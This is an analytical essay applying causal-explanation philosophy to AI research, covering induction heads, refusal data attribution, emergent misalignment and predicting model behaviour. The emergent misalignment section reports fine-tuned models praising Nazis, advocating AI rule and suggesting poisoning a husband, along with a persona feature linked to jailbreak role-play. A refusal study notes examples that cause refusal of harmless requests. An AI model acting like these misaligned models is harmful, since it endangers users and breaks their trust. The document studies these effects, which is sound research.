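A radio's power switch and tuning dial both affect what we hear, but the dial is the more specific cause because it selects among many stations, while the switch only turns the sound on or off. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, explains that a causal link is more specific the more states of the cause it matches with different states of the effect, and the closer the match is to one-to-one. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, examines a related distinction that biologists make between *instructive* and *permissive* causes.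 A single protein may trigger the growth of an entire body part, but it only permits the growth, as a switch would.

Disabling a whole layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku might stop the model from naming Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but it would probably ruin most other answers too. The features for Texas more specifically affect which capital the model names, since replacing them with the features for another place changed the answer to that place's capital.

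Woodward also calls a cause specific if it has one effect and few others. The electricity supply is not specific in either sense, because it determines whether there is a model at all, not whether the model prefers goblins to dragons. It is still an extremely stable cause, since no model can train without power. So a cause can do very well by one standard, such as stability, and explain almost nothing about a model's behaviour.

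### Induction heads

We can apply all three standards to *induction heads*, components of language models that researchers have traced to training data. Each layer of a model has several attention *heads*, which work in parallel. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

Suppose a story mentions "Orla Finch" and later "Orla" again, and each name is one token. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it, so the record at "Finch" shows that "Orla" came just before. At the second "Orla", the induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Finch" a more likely prediction for the next token. The model can do this even if it never saw the name in training. Researchers therefore think induction heads are important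 for *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later.

The strength of induction heads usually stays low early in training and then rises sharply over a short period. One possible explanation is that the model saw something unusual in the data just before the rise.

Chen and colleagues studied this in four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*). They adapted influence functions to a single head by considering only that head's weights and measuring how well it did its job instead of how well the model predicted text. They scored every training sample from the period when the heads emerged. Then they repeated the training with the same random seeds and data order, but either ignored the highest-scoring samples, up to 10% of the total, or inserted extra copies of them.

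Ignoring these samples slowed or suppressed the growth of induction heads, and duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same with randomly chosen samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded the same way. Yet the heads eventually reached similar strengths whether Chen and colleagues removed samples or added them, and they conclude that the formation of these heads is a "collective property" of the training data.

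The highest-scoring samples were very repetitive. They included computer code, database entries, XML and LaTeX markup, and one sample that repeated the letters "Aczg". But these samples were spread evenly through training instead of clustering just before the sudden rise. High-scoring samples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them into the period of rapid growth. The heads continued to grow stronger even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in that period. The researchers think the effect of repetitive text accumulates steadily, and the heads emerge once the model has seen enough of it.

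The invented case with 1,000 documents shows how removing samples could change the timing without changing the outcome. Suppose the model reads one document per step, in random order, and acquires the skill when it reaches the 50th with a repeated sequence:

| Change to the data | Documents with repeated sequences | Step at which the skill appears, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | About 250 |
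| Ignore 100 documents with repeated sequences | 100 | About 500 |
| Ignore 100 documents at random | About 180 | About 280 |
| Add copies of 100 documents with repeated sequences | 300 | About 180 |

Each change affects 100 documents, or 10% of the original data, and the model acquires the skill in every case.

In the Pythia models, particular groups of samples help to explain when induction heads formed, while the wider distribution of the data explains why they formed at all. The evidence for the first claim is strong because the researchers compared their changes with random ones. The second claim is less certain because they didn't train a model on text with very little repetition. Perhaps the heads would have formed on almost any natural text, in which case the amount of repetition would explain only the timing. If the second claim is right, the wider distribution gives an equilibrium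 explanation, since the heads formed despite many changes during training.

### How well does repetition explain the heads?

"Repetitive text" seems a more proportional description of the cause than "LaTeX and XML", and Chen and colleagues tested something close to this. They took the 2,000 most influential samples in their smallest model and had another language model describe the patterns in them and write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text made induction heads 10% to 16% stronger at the end of the test period in all four models. This suggests that the samples' effect came mostly from their structure rather than their subject matter.

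The result is also evidence of stability, because patterns found with the smallest model worked in models up to eleven times its size. In the largest model, they worked better than patterns found with that model itself, which strengthened the heads by less than 3%. But "repetitive text" describes the cause imperfectly. When the researchers inserted 100,000 samples into the smallest model's training, natural samples worked better than artificial ones. The artificial ones may have been too similar to one another, which would suggest that the data needs variety as well as repetition.

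Proportionality applies to the effect as well. Samples that strongly influenced one induction head tended to influence the others in the same model, and had much less influence on other kinds of head. These samples help to explain the growth of induction heads in general, so it would be too narrow to say that they explain why one particular head formed.

The amount of repetitive text is a somewhat specific cause of when the heads form, since inserting more natural samples had a larger effect on the timing. It has much less effect on how strong the heads finally become.

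In the experiments, changes to the data that strengthened induction heads also improved in-context learning, and changes that weakened the heads made it worse. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the heads contribute to this ability. However, repetitive text might also improve in-context learning through other parts of the model, and the researchers acknowledge that there may be hidden factors of this kind. They also cite work in which disabling induction heads in trained models made the models worse at learning from a few examples in the prompt. Disabling the heads avoids this problem because the training data stay the same.

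### Tracing refusals to training examples

Attribution to a single head requires knowing which head to study. For many behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, researchers don't know the whole mechanism. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) therefore used a simple formula in place of the mechanism. Their formula is a weighted sum of 75 features inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and it predicts how likely the model is to begin its answer with "I can't". They then estimated how a single training step on each of 200 examples would change the weights. Half the examples showed the model refusing a harmful request, and half showed it answering a harmless one.

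Some training examples were very unspecific causes. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusing and a feature for violent scenes, as expected. But it also strengthened the link between refusing and a feature for religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusing and a feature for copyright permission.

Habibi and colleagues looked for examples whose main effect was on the wrong features, and fine-tuned the model with and without them. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, the model responded appropriately to 79.5% of test requests, as judged by another language model. Removing the examples that human reviewers had confirmed as misdirected raised this to 84.0%, mostly by reducing refusals of harmless requests. An automatic filter with no human review raised it to only 80.0%.

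This is much weaker evidence than the results for induction heads. The improvement of 4.5 percentage points is nine answers out of 200, from one training run, and the researchers didn't compare it with removing the same number of examples at random. Their formula also predicted refusals correctly only 64% to 70% of the time. In one test, its accuracy was 69.6%, while always guessing the more common response would have scored 68.0%. An example can therefore have a large effect on the formula without having much effect on the model.

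### Can the standards choose the right level?

A pigeon trained to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target being red seems to explain this better than the target being scarlet, and proportionality is supposed to explain why. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that it can't. If we say that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet rather than cyan, then scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so the cause matches the effect perfectly, as proportionality requires.

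To avoid this, we could also require an explanation to cover every circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. "Red" would then be better than "scarlet", but "red, or offered food, or tickled" would be better still. Franklin-Hall considers whether stability could rule out the longer list, because each item on it causes pecking only under certain conditions, such as when there is enough light for the pigeon to see the target. But we can add those conditions to the list, which makes the link perfectly stable. The best explanation would then be an enormous list of every situation in which the pigeon would peck, which would explain almost nothing about why it pecked this time.

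Explanations of induction heads have the same problem. We could say that the heads formed because the data contained certain LaTeX files rather than certain novels, but that is too detailed. We could also say that they formed because at least one of three things happened: the data contained enough repetition, the developers copied the heads from another model, or someone set the weights by hand. That covers more possibilities but is a worse explanation.

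Blanchard replies that an explanation should identify changes that would have altered the outcome. From "The target was red", we learn that changing only the target's colour would have prevented the peck. We can't learn this from the longer list, which leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because someone tickled it. This is a good reason to leave handwritten weights out of an explanation of induction heads. Nobody set the weights by hand, so mentioning that possibility would only add a change that would have made no difference.

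The reply is less helpful for deciding which training data to group together. It relies on the fact that a target can't be two colours at once, whereas a pigeon can see a red target while being tickled. A dataset can contain both LaTeX and XML, so "LaTeX or XML" looks more like "red or tickled" than like "red". Yet it seems right to group them as repetitive text. The best reason for doing so comes from the experiment with artificial samples. The researchers could predict from the description "repetitive text", but not from a list of file types, that newly generated text with the same patterns would also work.

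Franklin-Hall is therefore right that the standards alone don't determine the correct level of description. For AI models, researchers can often still make progress by generating data that fit one description but not another and seeing which description predicts the result. But someone first has to think of the right descriptions to compare.

Another view is that more detail always makes an explanation better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sober's argument that the worst fault of extra low-level detail is that it "explains too much". A complete record of every weight at every step of Pythia's training would answer more questions about that run than the fact that the data contained repetitive text. But the record wouldn't show which details mattered, and Chen and colleagues had to retrain the models to find out. Sober could reply that this is a limitation of the record's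 readers, not of the explanation, but it is still a good reason for them to want the shorter explanation.

### Is any kind of cause special?

The *causal parity thesis* in biology is the view that genes have no special role in an organism's development. Its supporters point out that development also depends on many other parts of the cell, and that organisms pass on much more than genes to their offspring. Applied to AI, the thesis would imply that training data are no more special than the starting weights, the optimiser or the network's design, since a model's behaviour depends on all of them.

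A more specific cause seems to be a better explanation. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, which it uses to build a protein, and changes to the gene's sequence can produce an enormous number of different proteins. Other causes, such as the enzymes that do the copying, mostly affect how much protein the cell makes. Training data look specific in the same way. Developers could get a model to name almost any city as the capital of an invented country by changing the city given in the data. Changing the size of the training steps might stop the model from learning the answer, but it wouldn't let developers choose which city the model names.

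Weber shows that specificity alone isn't enough to make one cause a better explanation than another. Transfer RNA molecules match each group of three letters in messenger RNA to a protein building block. Changing these molecules as the cell worked could in principle produce a vast range of proteins from the same gene. A language model has a similar part, a table that maps each token to a piece of text. Someone could make an unchanged network print any text by rewriting this table as the model ran, but nobody would cite the table to explain the goblins.

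Weber's solution is to consider only *biologically normal* changes, meaning those that natural processes could cause and the organism could survive. Genes often vary in this way. But if a cell's transfer RNA started matching letters to different building blocks, the cell would make many other proteins incorrectly and die. Similarly, changing the token table would garble everything else the model wrote.

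Normal changes are harder to define for an AI model, because they depend on what developers do. Randomly drawn starting weights can have a large effect on behaviour, but nobody can choose a seed to get a particular habit. When developers fine-tune a model, they start from its existing weights, and choosing a model that already has the habit may be the easiest way to get it. So the starting weights can be a highly specific cause in one project and not in another.

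Ken Waters, another philosopher of biology, suggests looking at which causes actually vary within a group. If twenty models differ only in their random seeds, the seeds account for the differences between them, although all twenty needed the same data. Weber objects that this approach can't identify a cause when nothing varies. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin, for example, yet genes seem to have the same role in them as in other cells. This is less of a problem for explaining model behaviour, because the contrast in the question determines which differences to look for.

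The causal parity thesis is therefore partly right about models, because neither data, mechanisms nor optimisation is the best explanation for every question. But one of them can still answer a particular question better than the others. The data that run 7 and run 8 shared, for instance, can't explain why only run 7 has its habit.

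## Why does training on one narrow fault make a model misbehave broadly?

Google's penalty changed how a model behaved on the tasks it was practising, but training can also change behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models to write code that hackers could exploit. The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, wrote that AIs should rule the world, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. Researchers have since proposed explanations based on training data, internal mechanisms and optimisation, and have tested each of them.

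### The experiment and its control

The training set had 6,000 examples, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In each one, a user asked for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplied it with a security hole and no warning. On selected questions, most unrelated to code, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9%. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave such answers.

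*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that Betley's team also made. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure answers unchanged but altered the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on the second dataset still write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original insecure-code dataset, so a model can learn the fault without the broad misbehaviour.

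Each kind of explanation addresses a different contrast:

- **Data:** why do models trained on the original dataset misbehave broadly when models trained on the teaching version do not?
- **Mechanism:** what inside the fine-tuned model makes it give a bored user a dangerous suggestion, where the original model would give a harmless one?
- **Optimisation:** why did training produce a model that misbehaves everywhere rather than one that only writes insecure code, when both would fit the 6,000 examples?

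### Does apparent intent matter?

Betley's team suggested that the teaching version is harmless because the assistant's answers can be explained without assuming bad intentions. An assistant looks malicious when it slips security holes into a stranger's program, but not when a teacher has asked for them. The answers are identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the requests or from how the answers relate to them. Searching the answers alone for harmful passages would therefore miss the cause.

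But the teaching version does not always prevent the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it and put the usual test questions inside a prompt about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never when the questions were asked without that prompt. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. So in GPT-4.1 the teaching requests seem to have confined much of the misbehaviour to prompts that resemble them. The effect was far weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

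The control failed in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned it on both versions. Models trained on the original gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. Nadaf did find that the first training step moved the model slightly more towards misaligned answers with the original dataset, as expected. Apparent intent may therefore matter in this model too, but the effect was too small to show in its answers.

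Insecure code is only one of many datasets that produce the effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All the incorrect datasets made it broadly misaligned, while the correct versions did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. Subtle errors look more like deception, so this difference could support the idea about intent, but it may come partly from the scoring, which excluded absurd or satirical answers. Models trained on the cartoonish advice gave more of those answers.

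The amount of bad data also matters. Models trained on only 500 different examples of insecure code showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about a quarter of the health advice or about three quarters of the code was bad.

Training can make a model broadly misaligned without any bad example answers. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model wrote every answer itself and still became broadly misaligned. Since a bad reward had much the same effect as bad examples, an explanation that mentions only one dataset's contents describes the cause too narrowly, and "training that favours bad answers" is more proportional.

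Even that description may not cover every case. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on two odd but harmless datasets. Of the model's coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes, and 4.5% were misaligned after training on toilet humour and similar themes. When they rescored one set of answers with different judge models and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that malicious content in the data caused the misalignment, and rates from different studies are hard to compare.

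### The toxic persona

To find a mechanism, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions. They then added each feature's direction separately to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most strongly caused misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

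The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect of the ten. In ordinary text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, and different datasets raised the activity of different combinations of features.

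Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the persona selection model. Fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a character, learned in pretraining, who would give such advice. That character also behaves badly in other ways, so the model does too. The written reasoning of some reasoning models trained to give wrong answers mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models. The most effective feature, in Gemma 3 27B, was active on attempts to turn an assistant "evil" or "uncensored". Steering the model with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The best features in the other models had weaker effects, and in Qwen2.5-7B steering produced less misalignment than fine-tuning. Randomly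 chosen features from the same lists had almost no effect.

The 62% figure shows that the feature can make Gemma misbehave, but not that fine-tuning causes misbehaviour through it. Vetter and colleagues got mixed results when they subtracted features from fine-tuned models. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 lowered their misalignment rate to about 1%, but subtracting the features that had been best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not remove it across the different kinds of bad advice.

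Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened could reduce misalignment just as well. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature connected with being an assistant lowered the misalignment rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the helpful character as well as strengthen a bad one, and "the toxic persona" is too simple a name for the mechanism.

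### Why training finds the broad solution

Neither the teaching control nor the toxic persona explains why a model does not simply learn to write insecure code and leave everything else alone. Anna Soligo and colleagues addressed this in a 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. A narrow solution does exist, and they could reach it by penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects, much as Zhao and colleagues did with the goblin habit. Without the penalty, training found the broad solution. Soligo and colleagues explained this by comparing the two solutions on two measures:

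- **Efficiency** is how low a loss the solution reaches for a given size of change to the model.
- **Stability** is how little the loss rises when someone disturbs the solution slightly, for example by adding random noise to it.

The broad solution did better on both.

A simple calculation shows why a broad solution might be more efficient. Suppose that a model trained on bad financial advice can fit its examples by strengthening one "bad adviser" feature, which takes a change of length 1. To misbehave only about finance, it also needs a second change, which cancels the first whenever the subject is something else. If the second change also has length 1 and is independent of the first, the total length is

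√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

Weight decay penalises the square of the length, so it would penalise the narrow solution twice as much. Every training example is about finance, so the second change does not improve the fit to any of them and nothing offsets the extra penalty.

Stability matters because each training step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes changes to the weights somewhat random. Training is therefore less likely to settle on a solution that works only if the weights are exactly right. The free-energy formula also favours solutions that a wider range of weights can implement.

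This is an equilibrium explanation, which implies that different routes through training should usually lead to the broad solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this for one kind of variation, the *learning schedule*, which sets how large the training steps are at each point. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times with different schedules. Some shrank the steps steadily, and others repeatedly enlarged them again, which might move the model from one solution to another. The researchers then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour than the other.

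With only 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 320 questions it shrank to about 2 points, so most of it was noise. No schedule found a clearly better-behaved solution that fitted the data equally well. This gives Soligo and colleagues only modest support, because the search could have missed a narrow solution that was within reach. Zhang and colleagues also tested only one model on one dataset, and all the schedules minimised the same loss from the same pretrained weights.

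In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) place more emphasis on the course of training. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and on secure code, running each fine-tuning twice, and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version behaved significantly worse than the secure one. Only two of the twelve did so both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The tendency towards a broad solution evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

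Schreiber and Goldstein also tested versions saved during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average acquired 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before any significant misalignment appeared. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, this point came at step 8 of 40. They conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. Both findings may be right, because the loss can keep falling after a model writes insecure code nearly every time, as it becomes more confident in each token. It is less certain that the misalignment begins late. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version with no statistically significant difference, and a small difference could have been growing before that. In Nadaf's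 model, the first training step already made misaligned answers more likely, but so did a first step on harmless chats, so this is weak evidence about insecure code in particular.

A rival optimisation explanation is that the broad misalignment comes from LoRA, a restricted form of fine-tuning that most of these experiments use. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes that LoRA leaves the model no room to learn a specific skill, so it has to change its general character instead. In a test of LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50.

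The same post describes the results as "quite noisy" and says that discarding incoherent answers may have distorted them. Another reason for caution is that the similar peak in subliminal learning disappeared once Feng and colleagues tuned the step size for each rank, and nobody appears to have done that here.

### Where did the persona come from?

If fine-tuning strengthens features that already existed, something in pretraining must have produced them. To look for possible sources, Vetter and colleagues ranked a sample of one million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that had caused misalignment. Many of the highest-ranked documents were about villains, manipulation and domination. Others had no common subject but shared a mocking or cynical tone.

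They then tested whether such documents could cause misalignment by themselves. For three of the features, they chose 1,000 highly ranked documents, had a language model write a user's request for each, and removed web clutter while keeping the original text. Fine-tuning on these pairs did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in Gemma 3, and that model's answers were incoherent 32% of the time.

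The result was different when another model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. After training on these synthetic pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and under 10% of its answers were incoherent. With pairs based on random documents, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. So the subject matter affected misalignment, but only once a model had turned it into an assistant's answers.

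Stories about villains may still have produced the features. The experiment tested whether the documents cause misalignment during *fine-tuning*, when the model has already learned to represent villains, so they might have been essential earlier in training even if they add little at this stage. But a document can activate a feature without having helped to create it, and Vetter and colleagues don't know whether these documents were in the models' training data. Only pretraining models with and without such text would test directly whether it produces the features. Anthropic's claim about stories of evil AI still needs the same kind of test.

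It is also unclear whether the synthetic pairs worked because they were questions and answers or because a language model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the form matters more. They fine-tuned Qwen models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site, and the models became broadly misaligned. Human-written text can therefore have this effect, at least when it already answers a question.

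Zhang and colleagues made one dataset from the lowest-rated StackOverflow answer to each question and another from the highest-rated. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. This raises a different problem, because it is hard to see what bad character a model would infer from popular answers about chemistry.

### Is it an evil persona at all?

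Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that talk of an evil persona hides a more ordinary process, in which a model generalises most to prompts that resemble its training data. To measure the resemblance, they averaged the original model's activity across the training prompts, then calculated how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average.

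The closer a test prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Before fine-tuning, it was close to zero. However, the researchers grouped the prompts by distance, up to 20 at a time, and averaged the scores in each group. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so distance would probably predict the harmfulness of any single answer less well.

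Zhang and colleagues had less success predicting behaviour on individual questions. A model's activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in how well it behaved on that question afterwards. They point out that the original model can't be the whole explanation, because training it on different datasets leads it to misbehave on different questions.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how closely misbehaviour can follow the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the total, were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

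Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had simply been told to be evil. The instruction made models more harmful on average, but their harmfulness did not vary consistently with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general change of persona.

That counts against a persona that takes over everywhere, but not against one that some prompts bring out more than others. An instruction to be evil applies to the whole conversation, while fine-tuning could link the same character to particular subjects or formats, as it seems to have done with fish. Distance would then predict which prompts make the model misbehave, and the persona would explain why it recommends crimes instead of just giving bad medical advice. Li and colleagues' measure can't explain the kind of misbehaviour, because it gives each prompt a distance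 but does not describe the answer.

Li and colleagues' evidence about mechanisms is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' account. Earlier work had found that models trained on different bad datasets changed internally in nearly the same direction, as though they had all acquired the same trait. Li and colleagues found this only when the datasets had similar formats. In a Qwen model, the directions for bad medical advice and for unpopular aesthetic tastes had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they rewrote the aesthetic tastes as computer code, the similarity fell to −0.12. Changing only the format also reduced misalignment by about half on average.

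An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A mechanism found in a model trained on one dataset may therefore be a poor guide to a model trained on another. Nadaf's finding that three misaligned models shared a direction, with a similarity of 0.90, is consistent with this because all three had trained on advice.

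### How the explanations fit together

The optimisation account depends on the mechanism account, because misbehaving everywhere is the easier solution only if the model already has a mechanism that a small change can strengthen. Nadaf tested this link by having Qwen2.5-14B read the same responses twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf used the differences in the model's internal activity to identify a small set of directions that represent the speaker's character.

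Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to a model without the fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning uses something the model already had, though it comes from one model. Removing the directions after fine-tuning instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so the finished model may have had other ways to produce it.

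The optimisation account doesn't easily explain why blocking the broad solution also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the field it was trained on. If the broad solution is just the easier of two, blocking it should push training towards the narrow one. Perhaps a model can't learn to give reckless advice on one subject without some representation of recklessness, in which case the two solutions are less separate than the comparison of their efficiency suggests. But Nadaf measured both the narrow fault and the broad misbehaviour with the same judge's alignment scores, so anything that raised the scores everywhere would have made both disappear.

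The main alternative to this combined account is that fine-tuning on almost anything unusual erodes a model's earlier training, leaving harmful answers behind. That would explain the misalignment after fine-tuning on popular chemistry answers and odd aesthetic tastes. It also fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that the models that behaved best at the start deteriorated most, and Vetter and colleagues' finding that strengthening an assistant feature restores good behaviour.

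Wang and colleagues have evidence against the idea that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour by eroding safety training. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version. This version had no safety training to erode, although it had still learned to be a helpful assistant. They also restored good behaviour in a model trained on insecure code with only about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that the insecure code had not erased its earlier training. If erosion were the whole explanation, training on correct advice should have done as much damage as training on incorrect advice, but it did almost none.

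Erosion may well account for much of the few per cent of misbehaviour that follows training on harmless oddities, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the 35% that Gemma 3 reached after training on bad medical advice. The persona account explains the larger rates better, provided that "persona" means several features whose influence depends on the prompt. Nobody has explained why insecure code so rarely causes broad misbehaviour in smaller models when bad advice causes it in models with only 7 billion weights. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the format of the data is part of the answer, since requests for advice resemble researchers' test questions more than requests for code do.

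## Which explanations predict what a model will do?

Researchers explained most cases of emergent misalignment after seeing the misbehaviour. An explanation passes a harder test if someone could have used it to predict the behaviour. Developers may want to predict how a finished model will respond to unfamiliar inputs, how a model will turn out before they train it, or what a finished model is hiding. Inspecting a model's mechanisms helps a good deal with the first and less with the other two.

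### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept some strings of parentheses and reject others. Every acceptable string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, so that each closing parenthesis had an earlier opening one to match. Every unacceptable string broke both rules, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested.

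All the networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they classified new ones differently. Some applied the counting rule, and others came close to applying the nesting rule. A small group classified new strings by the first symbol alone, which none of them did on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks kept a circuit from early in training and learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

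The researchers used a network's activity on familiar strings to predict which rule it would apply to new ones. They looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the networks that followed this rule had no such head, so the method missed them.

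Knowing how a network was built and trained also helped, but mainly when the predictor had already seen networks with the same settings. Li and colleagues scored each predictor by AUROC, which measures how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A predictor that used only settings such as the number of layers and the weight decay scored 0.95, compared with 0.85 for attention heads. On networks with a combination of layers and weight decay that it had never seen, its score fell to 0.54, while the heads still scored 0.73.

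Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which answers a single model would get right. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, on five tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had at least partly identified. One task was to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits.

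Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the known mechanism is working on a new prompt. The researchers take the activity that represents an intermediate result when the model processes the new prompt, and copy it into the model's processing of familiar prompts that it answered correctly. If the outputs change as the mechanism implies, they predict that the model's answer to the new prompt is right. They compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's activity.

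On familiar price questions, a probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907 for counterfactual simulation. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. The probe had presumably learned a pattern that correlated with correct answers only when prices were in dollars. Across ten such changes to the five tasks, counterfactual simulation did best in eight, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

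### When a mechanism stops being a guide

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably signal how it will behave. Li and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they made every attention head give equal weight to all earlier tokens, networks with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less, as expected, but networks with another type followed it *more*. Heads of the second type had been making networks follow the rule less, even though their presence predicted that a network would follow it.

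Both results can be right, because the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues wanted to know whether one model's mechanism was working on a particular input, so they had to examine that mechanism. Li and colleagues wanted to know which rule a network had learned, and a side effect of learning a rule can reveal it as well as a part the network uses to apply it. Li and colleagues got a similar result with 79 language models that turned statements into questions and differed essentially only in their random seeds. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which models would turn "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but disabling those heads made almost no difference.

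A mechanism found on familiar inputs can be a misleading guide to what a model will do on new ones. Its components may behave differently, as a quarter of one type of head did in the parentheses networks. A component that seems unnecessary on familiar inputs may also be essential on new ones. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on new strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

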